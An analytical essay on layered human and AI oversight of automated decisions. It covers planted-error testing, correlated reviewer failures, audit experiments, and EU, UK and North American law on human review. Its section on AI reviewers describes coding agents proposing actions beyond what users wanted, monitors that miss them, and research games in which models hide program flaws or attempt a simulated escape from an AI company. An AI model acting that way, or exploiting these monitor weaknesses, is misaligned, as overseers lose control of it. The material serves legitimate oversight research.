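If Ann tests him only one night in a hundred, the reward for finding the missing money rises to $500. Rare tests need very large rewards, which a public agency may be unable to offer. The method also fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, or if whoever plants false claims in the benefits office warns the clerks.

Rahman also argues that an employer needn't prevent a monitor from taking a shortcut that no test could distinguish from proper monitoring, because such a shortcut must catch the same misconduct. For example, Bob may weigh the coins instead of counting them, provided he would still notice any missing money.

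Rahman points out that many organisations already plant errors. American airport security staff see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens, shops hire mystery shoppers, and some police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who handed them in.

Testing clerks with planted claims, as suggested earlier, also takes little time. To see how a clerk handles 50 of the system's real errors, the office would have to spend 250 hours rechecking about 2,500 decisions at six minutes each. It could write 50 faulty claims in a fraction of that time. If the clerk caught 40 of them, her true catch rate would probably be between 66% and 90%, though that range applies only to errors like the planted ones.

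### When both layers miss the same errors

A second layer is most useful when it catches what the first layer missed. Suppose the first layer misses a share m₁ of errors and the second a share m₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))

If each layer misses the same share m, this simplifies to m² + ρm(1−m). The table shows what happens to the benefits system's 200 wrong decisions a week if each layer misses 20% of them. The first layer misses 40 whatever the value of ρ.

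| Correlation | Both layers miss | Wrong decisions left | Caught by the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 | 32 of 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24 | 16 of 40 |
| 1 | 20% | 40 | 0 of 40 |

If the two layers' failures have a correlation of 0.5, a second layer that catches 80% of all errors catches only 40% of those the first layer misses. An office that tested its second layer on ordinary errors would therefore think its catch rate was twice as high as it is. Failures become correlated when reviewers in both layers use the same manual, read the same incomplete file or have the same prejudices. They may also become correlated when the second reviewer can see that the first has approved a claim. If clerks take less care because they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes, the first layer's miss rate, m₁, will also rise.

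### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that changing auditors' incentives can make them much more honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

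Gujarat's rules already allowed the regulator to strike off dishonest auditors and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The three-year limit resembled Laux's periodical mandates, but it had not kept the audits honest.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new auditing scheme. They chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

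Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. They were 80% less likely to file such false reports under the new arrangement. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

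Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Re-checks, for instance, give an auditor little reason to be honest if factories still choose their auditors and prefer lenient ones.

Nobody re-checked the colleges, but that did little harm. The colleges measured something physical, and they were not allowed to audit these factories themselves, so they had no clients among them to please. Duflo and colleagues also explain why they didn't need the planted errors that Rahman suggests. Pollution varies so much on its own that an auditor can't guess what a second reading will show. In the benefits office, by contrast, a clerk who approves every decision without reading it is right 98% of the time, so the office would need planted errors to expose her.

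### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A similar-looking scheme in the United States achieved almost nothing. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans, mostly about disability benefits. A team of its lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of draft decisions and reported any legal errors to the judge, who could correct them before the decision went out. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions at about the same rate, and courts sent both back to the Board about equally often.

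Ho and colleagues conclude that the review was probably ineffective "by design". The Board used it to produce an accuracy rate, which looked better when reviewers recorded fewer errors. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board told Congress and the public for over a decade that it was 91% to 95% accurate, and its performance figures affected its funding. Yet when reviewers had found no error and the veteran appealed further, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. This suggests that the reviewers were missing, or not counting, errors that mattered to the court, although the same rate can't be assumed for all such decisions because veterans are more likely to appeal the weak ones.

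The random selection makes this a strong test of whether reviewers corrected errors, but not of whether they deterred them. Every judge knew that the team might pick any draft. If this made judges more careful, it would have improved the unreviewed decisions too, and the comparison would not show it. Olken's audits on Java worked mainly through such deterrence, but the Board's judges had much less to fear than the village officials.

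GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the process in more detail. Reviewers recorded only errors they considered "undebatable", and most of the team had to agree before anyone sent the judge a memo, which the judge could ignore. GAO could not verify the accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had lost data. Over the previous three years, the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately.

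The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) lists questions that anyone designing such a review has to answer, including who reviews, whose work they review, how they select cases, what standard they apply and at what stage the review happens. The table compares the two schemes on these questions and adds one about consequences.

| | Gujarat's new scheme | Board of Veterans' Appeals |
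|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Outside engineering colleges | The Board's own lawyers |
| Whose work? | Private auditors' | Judges' |
| How do they select cases? | At random, 20% of readings | At random, 5–10% of drafts |
| By what standard? | A second physical measurement | Whether colleagues find the error undebatable |
| At what stage? | Soon after the audit visit | Before the decision goes out |
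| What follows from an error? | Lower pay in the second year | A memo the judge may ignore |

The more likely reasons for the difference are that Gujarat's re-checkers gained nothing from finding few errors, had an outside standard to apply, and could affect an auditor's pay. Case selection and timing are less likely reasons, because both schemes selected cases at random and the Board's reviewers stepped in earlier, when they could still prevent harm. The Board could also have used an outside standard, by judging its reviewers on how often the court sent back decisions in which they had found no error.

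Pollution is also easier to check than legal reasoning, because an instrument can measure it, while two honest lawyers can disagree about whether a judge has explained enough. The benefits office has both kinds of question. A re-checker can ask an employer what a claimant earned, but no outside record will settle whether an insurance payment counts as "regular income".

### AI that reviews AI agents

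Companies have begun to use AI as the second layer, since it can check every action at any hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that reviews any action its programming agent proposes that might do damage, and allows or blocks it. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about those actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

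In the test in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, this reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the testers caught six commands that the reviewer missed, so both missed 110 of the 1,053. Adding the testers to the AI reviewer would therefore have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. By the formula above, the correlation between their failures was only about 0.09, so the testers added little because they missed so many commands, not because they had the same blind spots as the AI. A careful person who missed 20% of the commands, independently of the AI, would have reduced the share to 2.2%.

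The reviewer did worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

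Consent is also the main problem in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests the reviewers built into Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks in which users often didn't state the limits of their requests. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

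| Test of the AI reviewer | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted (Anthropic) | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Actions outside unstated limits, three products (Yang and colleagues) | 143 | Missed 54% to 93% |
| The same actions with the limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 143 | Missed 8% to 26% |

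In this test the reviewers were almost unable to distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, while the other two blocked permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones. Using a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed far fewer forbidden actions with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block.

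Stating the limits helped much more. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request, for instance that the agent could delete only the user's own files from a particular project. The reviewers then missed far fewer forbidden actions and also blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no forbidden actions. Yang and colleagues took the added rules from their answer key, and real users will not state their limits so perfectly. But eight such statements covered all 128 tasks, and writing them is much less work than approving every action.

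The benefits office's income rule has the same gap. An AI reviewer told to block refusals that misapply "regular income" will have to guess whether insurance payments count, as the first system did. A person needs to decide this once and write the answer down for both systems.

### Models that share mistakes

Two AI models may also make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For two equally accurate models, a simpler version of this measure, which counts only whether answers are right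 or wrong, equals ρ in the formula above.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to thousands of difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

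Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, two excellent models used as layers may miss more errors together than their separate error rates imply. The models they tested are now old, and their mistakes on exam questions may overlap more or less than their mistakes on benefit claims. An office can measure the overlap by giving both models the same few hundred claims with known answers and counting how many errors they share.

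### Checking a more capable system

An office could avoid some shared mistakes by choosing a simpler model as the reviewer, but a simpler model may be unable to follow what the first one is doing. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the two models. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. In that system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven.

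More capable overseers did better in all four games, but the benefit varied. In a debate game, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. In a game about hiding a flaw in a program, the side hiding the flaw gained more from extra ability than the side looking for it. More capable models more often managed to write a working flaw, though they were no better at disguising it.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which checked a stronger one still. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the last system, the best such chain would succeed in 51.7% of cases in the debate game, only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The success rate was 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit, 10.0% for the flawed programs and 9.4% for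 a simulated escape from an AI company. Success rates fell further for stronger systems.

Adding more checks narrows the capability gap at each step, but every check has to succeed. Suppose overseers have a 300-point advantage over equally capable opponents, and the final system is 600 points more capable than the first overseer. A single check succeeds 15% of the time. With three checks, each across a 200-point gap, each check succeeds 64% of the time, but all three succeed only 26% of the time. Adding a fourth check would lower the chance that all of them succeed to 24%. Without the 300-point advantage, a single check is more likely to succeed than any longer chain.

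These percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The models are old and were playing roles in simple games. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains of several overseers without running such chains, and they assumed that each step succeeds or fails independently. Still, the results show that a benefits office can't count on a string of weaker models to supervise a stronger one. It needs a reviewer that is capable enough to judge the system's work and different enough from the system to notice mistakes it misses. The findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that such reviewers may become harder to find.

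### Where the human work goes

Suppose the office has an AI reviewer check all 10,000 decisions a week. It catches 80% of the 200 wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 right ones, so clerks receive 650 claims to examine. At six minutes each, that takes 65 hours. Rechecking a random 300 of the claims that the reviewer passed takes another 30 hours, and writing 50 test claims might take 25. Four clerks could do this work, whereas reviewing every claim would take 33 clerks. They would also find it easier to concentrate, because about one in four flagged claims would contain an error, compared with one in fifty of all claims.

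If the clerks recognised every error among the flagged claims, 40 wrong decisions would remain each week. But if the reviewer had learned from the same old decisions as the first system, it might catch only 40% of the errors and leave 120. The clerks would be about equally busy in both cases and would have little reason to suspect a problem. A random sample of 300 passed claims would contain about one error in the first case and four in the second, so the office could take several weeks to tell the two apart.

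A second layer replaces most of the hours that people spend on continual supervision, but it shifts their responsibility to setting the limits the reviewer enforces, devising the tests, settling the claims on which the two systems disagree, and deciding when to stop trusting either system. For decisions that can't be undone, the reviewer has to act before they take effect, and the office still needs a person with the time and authority to resolve the cases the reviewer stops.

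## What the law requires of human oversight

Data protection law, AI law and administrative law all limit what the benefits office may leave to software, so it can't arrange its clerks, samples and AI reviewers for accuracy alone. Depending on the rule, the duty falls on the office, the company that built the system or the official who signs the decision. An office can comply with most of these rules without catching any more errors.

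### A ban on decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a social benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions. A decision may be fully automated if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally need a law that authorises its software and protects claimants.

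The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It can use an exception, or it can involve a person in the decision so that it is no longer solely automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require this involvement to be meaningful, not "a token review", and require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

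Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that the GDPR holds controllers accountable for having a reviewer but sets no standard for the reviewer's work. She warns of "compliance washing", in which controllers care more about appearing to comply than about protecting people. An office that appoints a reviewer can conclude that Article 22 no longer applies and that it needn't tell claimants about the software. Claimants can therefore have fewer rights with a poor reviewer than with none, because they can't show that the review was a token one if they don't know about the software.

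Regulators do enforce the article when software acts alone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law according to Gore-Langton's (2026) *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*. Uber's software had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or rated too low, and Uber had told drivers too little about this. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. A case against an office with token reviewers would be harder to prove, because the regulator would need records of how long the reviewers spent on each file and how often they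 disagreed with the system.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The campaign group EDRi feared that the change would make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The first compromise text from the Council, which represents EU governments, dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October 2026. Parliament still had no position on 25 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), so the original article remains in force.

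### When a score counts as the decision

An office might try to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company and having its own staff make the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice largely ruled out this approach in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, who was then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how it had worked out the score, SCHUFA replied only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

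If the bank alone had decided to refuse the loan, neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025 it added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. They can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets, and must put any such claim to a regulator or court.

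The Court didn't specify how much a bank must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. But when scores are accurate, frequent agreement with them is weak evidence that staff depend on them, so a regulator could learn more by planting some false scores. If the bank's staff refuse creditworthy applicants whenever the score is falsely low, they are drawing strongly on it.

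### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, score people's credit or screen job applicants. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

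These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, but less of what they mean by self-control, since neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum workload. A provider could display the sentence "You may be relying too heavily on this recommendation" on every screen, and a deployer could send its clerks on a half-day course. Both could then show an inspector that they had taken steps to comply, even if the clerks still approved every recommendation.

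Another gap is that the Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging or the Australian software that cancelled jobseekers' payments. However, Article 26 partly fixes the problem Levitina identified. It requires deployers of most high-risk systems that help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used, even when an official makes the final decision.

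None of these duties applies yet. In June 2026, the EU gave final approval to a delay (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July.

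The delay was partly because the European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Without a recognised standard on human oversight, each provider has to work out for itself how to enable someone to "remain aware" of a bias.

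### Two people to confirm a face

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Article 14 requires measures that stop a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40 of every 100 false matches. If two checkers must both confirm a match, they let 16 through when their mistakes are independent and 28 when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, which is why "separately" matters.

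Laux's objection that two people are too few to average out errors is weaker here, because either checker can veto the match. But the veto also means that two checkers reject more correct matches than one would. If each independently rejects 5% of correct matches, together they reject nearly 10%.

The larger weakness of the two-person requirement is that EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. An agency can also comply only on paper by having two officers click "confirm" in turn.

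### The UK's weaker ban and stricter test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have been allowed to let software make most significant decisions alone, provided they inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

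The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The data protection regulator set out what this means in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence it
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
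- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The work of the people who designed the system doesn't count as involvement either. The office should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

This test is demanding, but the consequences of failing it are fairly mild, since an office can carry on if it provides the safeguards. For the benefits office, the safeguards might take much less work than review. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 claimants it refuses each week ask for a person to look again, and each request takes half an hour. That is 75 hours a week, or two and a half clerks instead of 33. But if 60 of the refusals are wrong and only a third of those claimants ask, at least 40 wrong refusals will stand.

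The draft also leaves some uncertainty about fixed rules. Under the ICO's definition, a system isn't making a decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Calculating someone's benefit seems closer to a decision, because it usually involves evaluating her circumstances. But an office with software like Robodebt's could still argue that the software only applies simple rules and so makes no decision.

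In mid-November 2026 the regulator, by then renamed the Information Commission, still described the guidance as forthcoming in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) had already found evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. More broadly, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that UK law gives large developers too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The EU's separate duties for providers are meant to prevent this.

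### The official's duty to inquire

The four safeguards don't apply when a UK official is meaningfully involved in a decision, even if AI advice largely determined the outcome. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older duty still does. It comes from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and the education secretary ordered it to abolish them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he hadn't established whether it could manage without their help. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

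Huq would apply those steps to the AI system as well as to the facts of the case. An official who relies heavily on a recommendation would need reason to think the system is suitable and reliable for that kind of decision. How much she must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the recommendation.

The obstacle is that courts rarely intervene. A public authority decides for itself how far to inquire, and a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information to decide. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that judges need not change the standard, because information about a system's reliability can become so central to a decision that ignoring it is irrational.

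Huq's reply works well when an authority ignores an obvious warning. The Robodebt officials knew that averaging almost always gave a different figure from a manual calculation, and an agency that knew this would struggle to defend billing people on an average alone. The reply works less well when the authority has a supplier's brochure that reports 98% accuracy. A judge could easily decide that this might have satisfied a reasonable authority, even though nobody could tell from the figure how accurate the system is for claimants with irregular income. The judge would probably need to apply Craig's closer scrutiny there. In either case, a claimant has to discover that the official used AI and then bring the challenge.

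The duty of human oversight concerns what clerks know about the system, which is a better measure of oversight than how long they looked at a file. The office can test the system once and share what it learns with every clerk.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement in decisions that could do more harm. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where harm is hard or impossible to reverse. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave older systems until June 2026 to comply.

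This is a sensible way to allocate limited attention, but departments score their own systems. A department could describe a refused benefit as reversible because it can pay the money later, even if the delay harms the claimant.

In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 tells federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and provide suitable human oversight. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and the memorandum doesn't give claimants a right to sue.

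State rules vary. California's apply to businesses from 1 January 2027 and cover significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. A business avoids them if a person makes the decision, provided that person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

### Fifty-four seconds a claim

The five reviewers in the benefits office had 54 seconds for each claim. The table applies each rule to them, assuming they are trained and free to overturn any decision. It treats the office as a federal one for the North American rules and as a bank for California's.

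| Rule | Is 54 seconds enough? | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | They can rarely weigh anything beyond the system's summary | The office needs a law that authorises the software |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Unclear | The Act sets no minimum time, but the reviewers may lack the "necessary support" | A fine, if a regulator takes that view |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Probably not, on the draft guidance | They can't take account of the relevant data in a long file | The office may continue but owes four safeguards |
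| UK duty to inquire | Possibly | A court would look at everything the office knew, including its tests of the system | A court may quash the decision if the office knew too little |
| Canada's directive | Yes, on paper | A person makes the final decision | None |
| US federal memorandum | The agency decides | Oversight has to be "suitable" | The agency may have to stop using the system |
| California's rules | Probably not | They have no time to analyse other information | The bank must notify customers and, in most cases, let them opt out |

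Whether the reviewer is meaningfully involved can differ from claim to claim. A one-page form with a single payslip takes less than 54 seconds to read, so the reviewer may be meaningfully involved in easy claims but not in difficult ones. The ICO's draft applies its criteria to every decision, so the office would owe the safeguards only to claimants whose files are too long to read in that time. It would have to log reading times to identify them, or else offer the safeguards to everyone.

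Earlier calculations suggested that reviewers should spend their 150 hours on the 3,000 refusals and leave approvals alone. In the UK, the office could do this and offer the safeguards to the people it approves, few of whom would use them. In the EU, an approved claim also has a legal effect, so the office would need a law that lets software approve claims. Checking a random sample of 300 decisions may be the most efficient way to learn the system's error rate, but the other 9,700 would still count as automated under the rules.

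Giving reviewers more time would satisfy the rules but might not help claimants. The reviewer described earlier corrected 120 of the system's wrong decisions each week but reversed 196 correct ones. With six minutes per claim and full authority, she would satisfy every rule that requires meaningful human involvement. Only the duty to inquire might lead a court to examine the quality of her work, and only if a claimant brought a case.

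### Proof before adoption

After finding that the policies he surveyed relied on oversight people can't provide, Green proposed a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval. This would move the burden to the agency from the claimant, who currently has to ask for a review.

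Good evidence would take effort to collect. If the office's clerks wrongly overturn about 1% of correct decisions, and the office wants to measure that rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, it needs to test them on roughly 6,100 claims known to have been decided correctly. At six minutes each, that means 610 hours of testing, which five clerks could finish in about four weeks. That is manageable for a system that decides half a million claims a year, but a small town that wants software to sort parking appeals would probably give up. Green might consider that a good result, although the town's existing clerks never had to pass such a test and may be worse than the software.

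The evidence also goes stale, so a single approval isn't enough for a system whose supplier updates it every few months.

Public approval can fail to protect people. Australia's Cabinet approved the package that contained Robodebt, but the proposal didn't mention income averaging. On Java, inviting more villagers to meetings did little to reduce missing money. A majority may also approve a system that treats an unpopular minority badly. Green's evidence requirement would help with the first problem if outsiders could inspect the tests. Minorities would still depend on courts and equality law for protection, because these can overrule a majority.

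### Making awareness of bias enforceable

The AI Act's clause on automation bias puts a psychological concept into law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines whether anyone could enforce it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes. The company that built the benefits system can design a clear screen, but the office decides that each clerk gets 54 seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require only awareness rather than regulate the risk itself.

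Proving a breach would be difficult. A clerk who approves a wrong refusal may have trusted the system too much, or she may have read the file carefully and made the same mistake herself. Automation bias means that people make more errors with wrong advice than without it, so an inspector would need to compare error rates with and without that advice, not just review one file.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for the bias. This would let the rules improve without new legislation. But the research is mixed and has not settled on a remedy, so a standard that cites it could let providers choose the study that suits them. Standards bodies also give a large role in drafting to companies, which have reason to prefer a warning message to a limit on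 workload.

A standard could avoid some of this by requiring measurements. The provider would plant errors in its system's output, have ordinary users review it at different speeds, and publish how many errors they caught. If users caught 60% when they spent six minutes on a review and 15% when they spent one, the provider could state a minimum review time in its instructions. Since Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, an office that allowed 54 seconds would be in breach, and an inspector could prove it from the office's logs. Providers would be tempted to test on unusually good users or to protect themselves by demanding unreasonably long reviews, so an independent tester would have to repeat some of the tests.

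### Auditing the system instead of the file

Caputo's proposal would move American administrative law from reviewing single decisions towards auditing systems. Caputo argues that governments need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to understand. Lawmakers and judges have responded by demanding records and procedures, which have become so numerous that they too are hard to follow. More recently, the Supreme Court has moved power away from expert agencies and towards judges, Congress and the President. Caputo thinks this makes government easier to understand but less capable.

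AI might offer a way out by making complicated decisions cheaper to understand, or more "scrutable" in Caputo's term. The scheme has three parts:

1. Agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, its versions, and how they evaluate and monitor it.
2. When an update changes a system so much that it amounts to amending the rule the system applies, the agency must go through a new legal process.
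3. Courts defer to an agency if it has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

The second part would have helped in Australia only if it also worked in reverse, so that a change in the law required a check of the software. Parliament there changed *must* to *may*, but the software stayed the same.

Caputo expects the work of oversight to grow more slowly than the volume and complexity of what agencies do, because they can reuse one evaluation across many decisions. The claim is sound for volume. If a full audit takes 1,000 hours and the benefits office needs one a year, that is about seven seconds for each of its 520,000 annual claims, and doubling the number of claims would halve the time per claim.

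Audits save less time the more often the system changes. If the supplier issued a new version every week and each needed a full audit, the office would spend 52,000 hours a year on audits, the same as reviewing every claim for six minutes. Agencies would therefore press for a narrow definition of a material change. But a small update can do great harm to a small group, and the agency may not know which updates are small until it has tested them.

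Complexity is a greater difficulty. Suppose the system uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each claimant. An auditor who wants to test how the facts interact has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three to check. Doubling the number of facts to 40 raises those totals to 780 and 9,880. Auditors don't need to test every combination, and AI can write and run tests at little expense. But somebody still has to know the right answer to each test, which takes legal judgement for a phrase like "regular income". Caputo's expectation therefore holds if most faults are simple or AI can reliably judge the results, but not if faults arise only in unusual combinations, as they may for AI agents that take hundreds of steps.

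If courts deferred to audits, agencies would also have a strong reason to produce flattering ones. The Board of Veterans' Appeals produced flattering accuracy figures when they affected only its funding, and an agency would be under more pressure if its audit could also win its court cases. Before deferring to an audit, a court would need to know whether the auditor was as independent as the auditors in Gujarat's new scheme and was re-checked as closely.
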